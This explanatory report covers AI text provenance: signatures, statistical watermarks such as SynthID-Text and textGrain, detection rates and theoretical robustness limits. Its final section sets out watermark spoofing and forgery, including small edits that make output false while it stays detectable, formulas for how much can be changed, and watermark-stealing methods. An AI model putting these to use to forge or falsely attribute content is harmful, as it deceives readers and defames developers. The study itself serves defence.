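# Edit-tolerant and content-binding provenance signals for AI outputs

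## What a provenance signal can show, and who relies on it

A provenance signal is evidence of where a text, an image or a recording came from. It can be inside the content, like a watermark (a hidden pattern that a matching detector finds), attached to it, like a digital signature, or stored in a separate database. AI developers use these signals partly because generated text and pictures now pass easily for human work, and partly because laws such as the European Union's AI Act require them to mark what their systems generate. Edit-tolerant signals can still be verified after certain changes to the content, while content-binding signals can be verified only if the protected content is exactly unchanged. The difference matters most when someone says that a company's model produced a particular output and the company denies it.

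### One changed word

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about drinking while on a certain drug. The model writes an answer of 200 tokens (the units a language model reads and writes, usually short words or pieces of longer ones), or about 150 words. One sentence correctly says, "It is safe to drink alcohol with this drug." The developer signs the answer, watermarks it and stores a perceptual hash of it. Somebody then copies the answer, replaces "safe" with "dangerous", leaves the other 199 tokens unchanged and posts the result as the chatbot's own words. The reverse edit, from "dangerous" to "safe", could kill a reader, and everything below applies to it too.

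The signature is based on a cryptographic hash, a short value that a computer calculates from data of any length. According to the hash standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), any change to the data will almost certainly change the hash. To sign the answer, the developer hashes it and combines the hash with a secret key, a number that only the developer holds. The developer also publishes a matching public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the secret key can sign, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The checker hashes the text she has received and tests the result against the signature. The test passes for the original answer but fails for the edited one, because the edit changed the hash.

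That failure carries little information, because an answer with one changed word, an answer with a stray space at the end and a text that no model helped write all fail in the same way. A pass carries a lot, provided that the developer has kept the key secret and the algorithm is sound. The algorithm's soundness is now harder to take for granted, since Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's newer post-quantum standards.

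A text watermark works statistically. At each step a secret key sorts the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the software nudges the model toward green. The detector holds the same key and counts green tokens. In its simplest form, the score that Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, use is

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

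where $T$ is the number of tokens and $G$ the number of green ones. Text that has nothing to do with the key should come out about half green, so 100 tokens in 200, give or take 7, and its score will be near zero. Say that the drug answer has 150 green tokens, for a score of 7.1. If the key derives each green list from the token just before, replacing "safe" can turn at most two tokens red: the new word and its successor. That leaves 148 green tokens and a score of 6.8. With a threshold of 4, which is a common default, the detector still finds the watermark. It would find it after ten such edits.

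A text's watermark score can stay the same after edits that make the text false. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took a short watermarked biography of Alan Turing, changed his dates of birth and death, made him American and replaced chemistry with musicology as one of his research fields. The score was 5.98 both before and after the edits.

A perceptual hash is a short value calculated from how content looks or sounds, so that similar content gets similar values. For text, the nearest equivalent is an embedding, a list of numbers from a model trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The developer stores the value for each output and later searches the store for close matches. The edited drug answer would very probably match. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) reports that embedding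 models often miss large shifts in meaning caused by small edits. A match therefore shows only that the developer has something similar on file. If the developer also kept the text, a person can compare the two versions and find the changed word. If the developer kept only the value, the match can't show what changed.

Any of these checks can produce a false positive, passing content that should fail, or a false negative, failing content that should pass. At a threshold of 4, unmarked text passes about three times in 100,000. Whether an error rate is low enough depends on how common the content being detected is. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one item in a hundred is synthetic, then among 10,000 items the detector flags 90 synthetic ones and 99 others,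 so more than half of the flags are wrong.

### What tolerance costs

The tolerance of a signal is the set of changes after which it still verifies. A signature tolerates no changes. The watermark in the drug example still verifies after any ten words in the text are replaced with any others. Designers want this tolerance because otherwise anyone could remove the watermark by swapping a few synonyms.

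A detector has no information about who edited a text or why. A watermark that survives a reader's light copy-editing will therefore also survive light edits by someone who wants to discredit the developer, and the altered text will still be attributed to the developer. Pang and colleagues call such attacks inevitable for a robust watermark, and hard to detect, since changing one token can make a whole passage false.

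The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much an edit changes a text's meaning. Replacing "safe" with "dangerous" changes one word but has a large effect, while a thorough paraphrase can change most of the words and almost none of the meaning. Some researchers have therefore trained watermarks to respond to changes in meaning but not in wording. This improves the trade-off, but the signal is then only as reliable as the model used to detect which changes matter, and a forger can look for cases that the model gets wrong, which can be easy to find. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers efficiently found pairs of images that look nothing alike but have close embeddings.

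A more modest design tolerates only edits that readers can't see. Feng and colleagues delete invisible characters and collapse extra spaces before they compute the edit-sensitive part of their watermark. This tolerance doesn't help forgers, but it also doesn't help someone who has retyped the answer from memory or whose copy is missing a sentence.

A provenance signal that tolerates no edits makes it harder for an accuser to show that a model wrote a text. Lin and colleagues show that when a scheme embeds an ordinary signature in the text, changing a single bit of the signed part makes the check fail, even though the text is almost identical to what the model wrote. Someone who wants to hide the source can make that change deliberately, and a careless copy-and-paste can make it by accident. A developer who wants to disown the output can then truthfully report that the text does not verify.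 Tolerating more edits makes this harder, but it also helps forgers.

### Three questions that people run together

A provenance signal may address whether content is AI-made, whether a particular developer's model made it, or whether that model produced exactly these words or pixels. Feng and colleagues call the second provenance and the third tamper evidence. Jia and colleagues also distinguish the content's origin from whether it is true and whether anyone authorized its use.

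In the drug example, this developer's model wrote all but one word of the edited answer. The watermark score of 6.8 reasonably indicates that the text came from the model, but it is a false positive for anyone asking whether the model produced this exact text. The failed signature correctly shows that the exact text is not the model's output, and becomes a false negative only if someone takes it to mean that the text did not come from the developer. Neither tool has malfunctioned; the errors come from using a result to answer a question the tool doesn't test.

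A yes to the question about exact content nearly always answers the other two, but a no answers neither. The exception to the first case is that a user can get a model to repeat a human's paragraph word for word. A missing signal is even weaker evidence than a no. Jia and colleagues treat an absent watermark as inconclusive outside the services that take part in the marking scheme, since someone may have run a model without the marking component.

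A valid signature proves only that the holder of a key signed some data. The signer asserts that a model generated the data, but the signature does not prove it. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the responses of AI services, states that its signatures do not prove that an output is true or that a particular set of model weights produced it.

Most people who use provenance signals never need to answer the exact-content question. A developer that wants to keep its own model's output out of its next training set can scan the web for its watermark, and loses little if it mistakenly discards some human writing. A regulator enforcing a labeling rule mostly cares whether content is AI-made. A teacher who suspects a student of using AI needs more evidence, ideally the passage the student copied, to judge whether the use was permissible. Newsrooms have a harder task. Jia and colleagues describe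 a recompressed video that reaches a newsroom after passing through several accounts. Part of the scene was filmed, part was generated, and the soundtrack was replaced. No single label fits the whole file, so the newsroom has to assess each part separately.

### Who must prove what, and to whom

The exact wording becomes decisive when somebody wants to hold a developer to an output.

In a variant of the drug example, the drug is in fact dangerous with alcohol and the model did write "safe". A patient drinks, falls ill and produces the answer. The developer denies that the model wrote it, so the patient has to convince a court, a regulator or a journalist that it did. A signature would be the best evidence, because NIST's standard describes signatures as something a recipient can show to a third party, so that the signer cannot easily repudiate them later. But she would need the signed text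 intact, and people in her position often have a screenshot instead.

Even if a watermark survives in the patient's copy, the developer holds the key and runs the detector. According to *VOW* (2026), a proposal for auditing watermarks, an outsider would need to have the text tested without disclosing it to the provider, verify the result independently, and keep a record that others can later check against a commitment the provider made beforehand. A positive result would show that the model wrote something very close to her text, but the developer could still reply that the watermark would have survived a change from "dangerous" to "safe", so the disputed word would remain as uncertain as before.

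The burden is quite different when the output is a fabrication. In May 2024 users mocked AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results, for strange and dangerous advice. In its post *AI Overviews*, Google conceded some of the errors but also complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". Quartz reported that answers telling people to put glue on pizza and eat a rock a day had gone viral, and that some of the screenshots in circulation were real. But Liz Reid, a Google vice president, wrote that results on leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Among the viral cases, the same Quartz article listed a reply suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Readers had to weigh Google's word against a picture, and Google's own records could show that an answer had never appeared only to people who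 already trusted the company.

A more skilled accuser can forge a watermark. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) describes an attacker who generates violent propaganda with an open model and then adds a provider's watermark to it, which exposes the provider to reputational damage and possibly legal liability. *Reject and Report* (2026) describes the same attack with images, and also describes adding a watermark to a genuine photograph to make it look AI-made. The small false-positive rates that watermark designers quote don't protect against forgery. The three-in-100,000 figure above applies only to text written independently of the key. Lin and colleagues call that guarantee soundness, and they point out that it excludes anyone who has seen watermarked output, which a forger can get by asking the model a question. The developer needs a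 separate guarantee against forgers, called unforgeability, which means that nobody can make content verify if it is far from everything the model gave them.

People can disagree about what counts as "far" without anyone lying. A pharmacist pastes the drug answer into a patient leaflet, rewrites a few phrases, changes "safe" to "dangerous" out of caution or by mistake, and prints it. A patient then stops taking a drug that she needed. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) notes that once a watermark is robust, it is unclear where edited model text ends and spoofed text begins. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single yes-or-no rule for closeness could capture the range of decisions people make about attribution. The parties need the original text. The developer has to show that its model wrote "safe". If the error had been the model's, the pharmacist would have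 to show that it was there before the editing began. Neither a watermark score nor a failed signature on the leaflet can establish either point. The developer's logs would help if the pharmacist had reason to believe them, and so would a signed transcript of the conversation that the pharmacist had kept.

Provenance signals concern whether a model produced an output, and how much of it. Legal liability is a separate question, and the liable party may not be the company that trained the model. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts and regulators are holding businesses responsible for what their chatbots tell people, and many of those businesses rent the model from another company. Jia and colleagues point out that people share accounts and lose control of them, and that the person who publishes something may not have generated it. An institution therefore still has to connect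 the technical finding to somebody's conduct before it assigns responsibility. Even if the patient proved that the model wrote "safe", she would still have to argue about whether she was entitled to rely on it and which company owed her a better answer.

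## Text watermarks in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put statistical watermarks into text their models write. Google was using one in Gemini by 2024, and Anthropic followed in August 2026 and OpenAI in October. A patient who kept only the text of a chatbot's bad advice would have to rely on one of these watermarks to show that the chatbot wrote it. The companies use two designs, SynthID-Text and textGrain. Both are easier to understand after the older green-list scheme from the drug example.

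### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed the green-list scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Before the draw, the watermarking program feeds a secret key and the preceding token (or several) into a pseudorandom function, whose results look random to anyone without the key but can be reproduced by anyone with it. The result determines which half of the vocabulary is green at that step, and the program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.

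A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's sampling weight by about 7.4. If only two words are possible, one green and one red, and they were equally likely before the bonus, the green one now has an 88% chance. The green/red split changes with the context, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next, and the text doesn't consistently favor particular words in a way a reader would notice.

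The detector doesn't need the model. It recalculates each split from the key and the text, counts the green tokens, and computes a score, which is the number of standard deviations by which that count exceeds the half expected by chance. Each token in unrelated text is like a coin toss, with a variance of 1/4, so the standard deviation for $T$ tokens is $\sqrt{T/4}$. The drug answer had 150 green tokens out of 200, which gives a score of 7.1. Fewer than one in a trillion unrelated texts would score that high by chance.

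If the share of green tokens stays at 75%, the score is $0.5\sqrt{T}$. A 50-token answer then scores about 3.5, which is below the usual threshold of 4, and a 400-token answer scores 10. Because the score grows with the square root of length, a text that has lost half its surplus of green tokens must be four times as long to get the same score.

The watermark also depends on the model having a real choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can come next, whatever its color. Suppose the model gives a red word a 99% chance and its green alternatives 1% between them. The bonus raises the alternatives to about 7%, so the model still nearly always picks the red word. Such forced choices are common in arithmetic, code and quotations.

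A drawback of the green-list scheme is that it changes how often the model uses each word, even averaged over all possible keys. Suppose the model would write "overcast" 90% of the time and "grey" 10%. "Overcast" rises to 98.5% under keys that make it green and "grey" red, and falls to 55% under keys that do the reverse. About half of all keys give the two words the same color and leave "overcast" at 90%. The average for "overcast" over all keys is about 83%, so the model writes "grey" about 17% of the time instead of 10%.

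### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each new token through a tournament. The software draws a pool of candidates at random from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear in the pool many times. It gives each token a 0 or a 1, determined by the watermark key and the last few tokens. It then pairs off the candidates, and in each pair a 1 beats a 0, while ties are settled at random. The winners go through further rounds, each with newly assigned 0s and 1s, until one candidate is left and becomes the next token. With 30 rounds, the pool would need more than a billion candidates, so in practice the software calculates how the tournament would change the probabilities and draws once from the result.

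The reason that the average doesn't move is visible in a single round. Let $p_x$ be the model's probability for word $x$, let $g_x$ be the 0 or 1 that the key gives it, and let $\bar g$ be the average of these values over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities. Counting the ways that $x$ can win its match gives

$$P(x \text{ wins}) = p_x\,(1 + g_x - \bar g)$$

Each word's value, including $g_x$, is 1 for half of all possible keys. Averaged over keys, $g_x$ and $\bar g$ are therefore both 1/2 and cancel, leaving $p_x$. In the weather example, the probability of "overcast" rises from 90% to 99% with a key that favors it and falls to 81% with a key that favors "grey", which averages to exactly 90%. The same argument applies to the next round, because it starts from the first round's winners.

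To detect the mark, the software recalculates the zeros and ones for the tokens in the text and averages them over tokens and rounds. Unmarked text averages about 1/2, and marked text averages more.

Researchers call such a scheme distortion-free, but the term describes an average over keys, and Google serves answers with a key it has already chosen. The average still holds because the preceding tokens also enter the calculation, so each new context acts like a new key. A context that recurs, as contexts often do in code, would favor the same words again. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on a rival watermark, explains that SynthID-Text deals with this by sampling normally whenever a context repeats. According to Anthropic's post, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in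 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

OpenAI's textGrain also keeps the model's average probabilities unchanged, but by a different method. According to OpenAI, the system prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities at each step, which average out to the original. The key determines which version is used, and the model makes a fresh random draw from it. Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, gave a simplified example in *China Science Daily* (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). In it, the model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%.

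The fresh draw adds variety. In some earlier schemes, the key and the context fixed the next token completely, so the same prompt gave the same answer every time. textGrain sets a budget for how much of the model's randomness the key may use up, and OpenAI says it built its own method to control this trade-off better than SynthID-Text allows. The design makes the watermark harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyzed mathematically how much of the watermark has to survive human editing for any detector to find it. In a text of 10,000 tokens where the model was about 90% sure of each one, and ignoring constants, textGrain in its basic form needs about 10% of the positions to keep their signal, compared with about 3% for a well-known scheme in which the key fixes each token. They attribute the gap to the small, fixed number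 of adjusted versions rather than to the budget, so OpenAI could narrow it by using more versions.

### What the companies have switched on

Every Claude model released since August 2, 2026 has watermarked its text from launch, using what Anthropic's post identifies as a version of SynthID-Text. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic introduced it because of the EU's AI Act but doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. According to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has since added the watermark to many older models. Some of those may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

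OpenAI uses text watermarks more sparingly. On October 5, its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced that it would mark text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding agent, for users in the EU. Customers anywhere who build on its models can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. OpenAI had hesitated for years. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had had a text watermark ready for about a year, amid internal debate. A ChatGPT answer from outside the EU will therefore usually have no watermark, so a negative test can't rule out ChatGPT as the source.

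Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini and, according to its developer site, has released the code so that other developers can mark their own models' output. The code alone doesn't let an outsider test whether a text came from Gemini, because detection requires the key used to mark it.

Anthropic says that nobody could recover a person, an organization or a chat from the watermark or its key, and OpenAI says that its signals include no details about the user, organization or prompt. This protects privacy, but it also means that if a patient's text tests positive, the developer can't use the watermark to find the chat in its logs and see what the model was asked.

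She would first have to get the text tested. Anthropic's detector is in private preview. According to the company's help page, those who can apply include public authorities such as regulators and the police, journalists and fact-checkers, researchers and educators, civil society groups in the EU, and some companies that must check their own output. Patients aren't listed, but she could take her text to a journalist or regulator. OpenAI's text detector is open to research, academic and similar institutions that study how provenance signals work. OpenAI reviews each application and currently treats all others as out of scope, which seems to exclude her lawyer. OpenAI also runs a public checking website, but it covers only images, audio and PDF files.

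### What a positive result means

According to Anthropic's post, a positive result means that Claude was likely involved with the content at some point. The test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. OpenAI says that its detector can't show how much of a text its tools generated, or whether the model edited something the user had uploaded.

Press coverage of Claude's watermark focused on people who write their own text and use the model to tidy it. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) warned that communications teams using Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release could stamp it with an AI signature. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the Act exempts text that a model only proofread. Anthropic's help page also says that proofread text can carry the mark,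 but its post on the method argues that light proofreading will often leave too little to detect. The mechanism supports this, because when a model copies out a human's paragraph and fixes two commas, nearly every token is a forced choice, like "Mathematica" above.

The three uses that Axios lists should therefore add different amounts of watermark signal. Formatting adds almost none, because the words stay the same. Cleaning up text adds signal in proportion to how much the model rewords it. A translation carries the full watermark, because the model chooses every word.

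Translation makes it difficult to blame the developer for what a watermarked text claims. Suppose a man writes a false accusation against his neighbor in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it into English. The translation will test as strongly positive for the watermark as an accusation Claude had invented. If he then posts it and says that Claude made up the accusation, the watermark will appear to support his claim, even though the detector worked correctly and he neither forged the watermark nor needed the key. The same problem arises when a user dictates the claims in a prompt and asks for better prose.

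The ambiguity also protects a developer that is at fault. If its model made up the accusation, the developer can say that the user may have supplied it, and the watermark can't disprove this. A positive result shows that a model chose many of the words. Holding the developer responsible for the content also requires knowing what the user asked for and what text the user supplied, and the watermark records neither.

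The watermark helps an accuser most when the complaint is about the wording itself. If a translation reverses the meaning of a dosage instruction, the watermark suggests that the model's wording caused the error, and the patient can show the mistake by producing the original instruction. She would still have to rule out a later edit to the disputed word.

### How often the detectors find the mark

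The *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text reported detecting the watermark in 85% of 400-token answers from Gemma 7B, a small open Google model, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. Both figures are at a 1% false-positive rate.

OpenAI's tests of textGrain in October 2026 also used a 1% false-positive target. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower", which fits the fact that mathematical text leaves few free choices of wording.

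Detection also varies by language. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages and measured the share of watermarked answers it detected in each. The rate was highest in Spanish, at 69.0%, and lowest in Romanian, at 42.2%. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for every language below 60%, which raised the rates.

Rewording does far more damage than any of this. 樊 reports a test on 400-token passages in which the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% after OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% after it replaced 25%. A detector that recalculates its pattern from the preceding tokens loses more than the changed word. If it uses the previous three tokens, a token keeps its signal only when it and those three are all intact. This holds for 66% of positions when 10% of tokens are changed at random, and for 32% when 25% are changed.

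This simple model is close to what OpenAI measured. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a drop in detection from 92% to 66% means the average score fell by about a quarter, and a drop to 17% means it fell by a bit over 60%. For a watermark that looks back two or three tokens, the model predicts falls of 27–34% and 58–68%. Because the score grows with the square root of the text's length, a text that has lost 60% of its signal needs to be about six times as long to be as detectable as before, and an ordinary chatbot answer is too short for that.

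OpenAI warns that substantial paraphrasing or translation can make its watermark undetectable. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but replacing every word will. It adds that one could then dispute whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point about authorship, but it doesn't much help someone whose complaint is about the advice in the text, which can survive a full rewrite.

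Detection can also fail on unedited text. Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model accepts or replaces them. The replacements are hard to watermark in the same way, and they made up about a third of the text in experiments by Sander and colleagues at Meta. The researchers ran several schemes on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested for the watermark in 200-token answers at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. They tuned the schemes to give equally varied answers.

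| Scheme | Detected, ordinary generation | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain, with OpenAI's recipe for speculative decoding | not tested | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

OpenAI's recipe made generation slightly less efficient, with about 5% fewer tokens per round of drafting. Meta tested its own versions of its competitors' methods on somebody else's model, so the 50% is not a measurement of Claude or Gemini. Meta also has an interest in its own scheme coming out ahead. Still, the comparison shows that a watermark's published detection rate can depend heavily on how the company runs the model.

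Independent tests also suggest that watermark performance depends on how predictable the text is. For their 2026 benchmark, *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues tuned eight watermarking methods and ran them on seven tasks that ranged from tightly constrained to open-ended. The methods struggled to perform consistently across the tasks.

The strength of a detection as evidence also depends on the error rates behind these figures. A 1% false-positive rate corresponds to a score of only about 2.3, whereas the 150-green-token example scored 7.1. A threshold of 2.3 is acceptable for a researcher scanning thousands of texts, but someone accusing a company over a single text needs to know how far the score exceeded the threshold. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark.

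### The limit on surviving edits

Better designs can improve on these rates, but only up to a limit. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves exactly where that limit is. The paper reduces a watermark to a code. A secret key produces a codeword, which is a string of symbols from an alphabet of size $q$ ($q = 2$ for bits). A detector with the key then receives a string and must decide whether it is an altered copy of the codeword or unrelated to it.

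The detector has to meet two requirements. The first is soundness: it must almost never flag a string that somebody chose without knowing the key. The second is robustness: it must still flag the codeword after somebody has altered some fraction of the symbols, each one independently of the rest. The theorem gives the largest fraction for which both are possible:

$$\alpha^* = 1 - \frac{1}{q}$$

For bits, that is one half.

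Replacing every symbol in the codeword with one drawn at random from the alphabet changes about a $1 - 1/q$ fraction of the symbols, since about one in $q$ stays the same. The result is a random string that keeps no information about the codeword. Soundness requires the detector to ignore this string, but robustness to that many changes requires the detector to flag it, so no detector can satisfy both.

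This limit holds regardless of computing power or the scheme's design. Even a detector allowed to wrongly flag up to half of all unrelated strings will miss about half of the altered codewords beyond the limit. Francati and colleagues also show that the limit is tight by constructing codes that work at any rate of change below it.

The theorem's limit of one half applies to encoded bits, not words. If each symbol is a whole token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit $1 - 1/q$ is 99.999%, so the theorem doesn't rule out a watermark that survives changes to almost all tokens. But a green-list text encodes only one bit per token, its color. If someone rewrites the whole text without the key, the new colors match the old ones about half the time by chance, so about half the bits change. This is right at the limit, and the score drops to about zero.

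Current systems fail at far fewer edits than the theoretical limit allows. OpenAI's detector missed five in six passages when a quarter of the words had changed. The codes that reach the limit use long codewords whose symbols the designer can choose freely, while a chatbot's answer may be 200 tokens long and has to make sense. There is room for improvement, and longer texts would help.

The theorem rules out a watermark in the wording that survives any amount of rewording. Francati and colleagues suggest that going much further would take new ideas, perhaps marks that depend on the content's meaning or structure. Until someone builds a reliable mark of this kind, a patient who wrote down the chatbot's advice in her own words may have an accurate record of it, but she won't be able to use a watermark to show that it came from the chatbot.

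## Edited text that still carries the watermark

OpenAI's detector still found most watermarks after a tenth of the words had been changed. Its detection does not depend on meaning, so it would probably have done about as well if the changes had made the passages false. Anyone can therefore change a few words in a genuine answer to make it false or offensive, then present the result as the model's. Pang and colleagues named this piggyback spoofing and gave the first full demonstration of it in 2024.

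### The 2024 experiment

The researchers tested three watermarks on two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The first was the green-list scheme, in which the preceding token determines which tokens are on the list. Unigram, a simpler variant, keeps the same green list for the whole text. Exp uses a long list of secret random numbers, rather than a green list, to steer each choice of token. The models answered 500 prompts in at most 200 tokens each, or 70 for Exp, whose detector is slow.

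In one test, the researchers inserted words from a list of 200 toxic words at random places in watermarked answers and measured how many they could add before the detector stopped flagging the text as watermarked. With LLaMA-2, the median was more than 20% of the answer's length under all three watermarks, or over 40 toxic tokens in a 200-token answer. OpenAI's moderation model, which estimates how likely a text is to break the company's content rules, gave the altered answers a median score above 0.8 out of 1, compared with an average of about 0.01 for the originals.

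Few readers would be fooled by these texts, since forty insults scattered at random look like vandalism. The other test was closer to what a careful forger would do. Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each answer to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. With the green-list scheme on LLaMA-2, 94% of the edited answers still scored above the threshold of 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 both fluent and wrong. In one, Usain Bolt's eight Olympic gold medals became three, and the score fell from 6.15 to 5.58. In another, the events of the first Harry Potter film moved from 1991 to 2991, and the score fell from 4.57 to 4.47. The published examples lost at most one point, and all stayed above the threshold.

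Later work found the same weakness in newer models and watermarks. In *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, An, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four existing watermarks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by reversing the sentiment of watermarked texts or inserting hate speech into them. They measured detection by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the watermarked group scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. After the edits, ROC-AUC was still between 90% and 100% for all four watermarks, including one that takes the meaning of the preceding text into account.

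### Why the score barely moves

The drug answer from earlier had 200 tokens, 150 of them green, and a score of 7.1. Suppose a forger changes ten separate words in it. With a one-token window, each change disturbs two tokens, so 20 in all. About 15 of those were green before. Their new colors are coin tosses, so about 10 will be green afterwards. The expected count falls from 150 to 145, and the score becomes

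$$z = \frac{145 - 100}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 6.4$$

Even if all 20 tokens turned red, the score would be 4.9 and the detector would still flag the text. Each edit removes half a green token on average, and the answer can lose about 21 green tokens before its score drops below 4. The forger can therefore make 43 edits, more than one word in five, but usually needs only one to introduce a false medical claim.

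A longer window reduces the number of edits a forger can make while keeping the watermark detectable. If a token's color depends on the three tokens before it, each edit disturbs four tokens, ten edits lower the score to 5.7, and the forger can make at most 21 edits. Feng and colleagues note that existing schemes use windows of one to three tokens, which keeps them all fairly tolerant of edits. Unigram has no window, so an edit disturbs only the changed token, and the forger can make about twice as many edits as under the one-token scheme.

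Adding text is cheaper than changing it. Let $z$ be the score of an answer with $l$ tokens, and suppose the forger adds $s$ tokens written without the key. About half of the new tokens are green, so the surplus of green tokens stays the same, while the standard deviation grows with the length of the text. The expected score becomes

$$z' = z\sqrt{\frac{l}{l+s}}$$

and it stays above a threshold $\tau$ as long as

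$$\frac{s}{l} \le \frac{z^2 - \tau^2}{\tau^2}$$

For the drug answer, $z^2$ is 50 and $\tau^2$ is 16, so the forger can add 2.125 times the original length, or 425 tokens. The forger would then have written two thirds of the text, but the detector would attribute all of it to the model. Pang and colleagues proved the formula for Unigram, where added text doesn't change how neighboring tokens are scored, and about 86% of the limits they measured satisfied it. Most real answers allow less added text than the drug answer. For the Harry Potter answer, which has a $z$ of 4.57, the formula allows added text of about 30% of the original length.

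Anything that makes a watermark easier to detect after honest editing increases $z$, lowers $\tau$ or reduces the damage per edit, and so also lets a forger change more of the text without losing the watermark. With a threshold of 2.3, which corresponds to the 1% false-positive rate in OpenAI's tests, the watermark in the drug answer would remain detectable after about 1,600 added tokens instead of 425. Pang and colleagues concluded that a robust watermark can't by itself prove that content is authentic, and suggested pairing it with a fragile one.

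### Forging the watermark from scratch

In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues point out that a piggyback spoofer relies on the real model for most of the words, needs a fresh answer from it for every fake, and can't get much help on subjects the model refuses to discuss. Learned forgery avoids these limits. The forger collects many watermarked outputs, infers part of the pattern from them without seeing the key, and uses a different model to write new text that follows the pattern. The forger can then produce text on any subject without going back to the original model.

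A piggyback forger needs one watermarked answer, but forgers used to need many. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev published a watermark-stealing method in 2024 that compares how often words follow one another in watermarked text and in ordinary writing. When they and Gloaguen reran it for the later study, they gave it 30,000 outputs of 800 tokens each, or 24 million tokens. They gave a rival method, which trains a model to imitate the watermarked outputs, 640,000 outputs of 256 tokens each, or about 164 million tokens.

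Recent methods need much less training data. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 100 pairs of texts, each an unmarked passage and a watermarked paraphrase of it. The model then reworded new passages to make the detector flag them, and a forgery counted only if it kept the passage's meaning. Against PF, a watermark designed to leave the language model's average word choices unchanged, 62% succeeded, compared with 6% for earlier methods with up to 10,000 training examples. That comparison exaggerates the progress somewhat, because PF was unusually hard for the older methods. Imitation training with 10,000 examples succeeded 36% of the time against the ordinary green-list scheme and 42% against a variant of it, even with a smaller attacking model.

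Forgeries can also pass the detector and still read badly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, ran two forgery methods against the green-list scheme in four settings, with 100 forged texts in each. The detector accepted 98–100% of the texts from De-Mark, but only 47–64% both passed the detector and got an adequate grade from an automatic quality judge. The detector accepted only 0–1% of the texts from the 2024 stealing method, and none of those also got an adequate grade.

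Some of the gap comes from the methods' different access to the watermarked model. De-Mark queries the model interactively and uses its scores for candidate words, while the stealing method works from finished outputs. Watermark strength may matter too. Gloaguen and colleagues doubled the usual bonus for green words, from 2 to 4, to get high forgery rates from the stealing method with a three-token window, whereas Li and colleagues kept it at 2.

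*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports that the stealing method also failed to produce useful forgeries against a new watermark based on meaning, but notes that this result covers only one attack, which nobody had adapted to this design. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes a new adaptive method that can steal any watermark that adjusts the model's scores for words.

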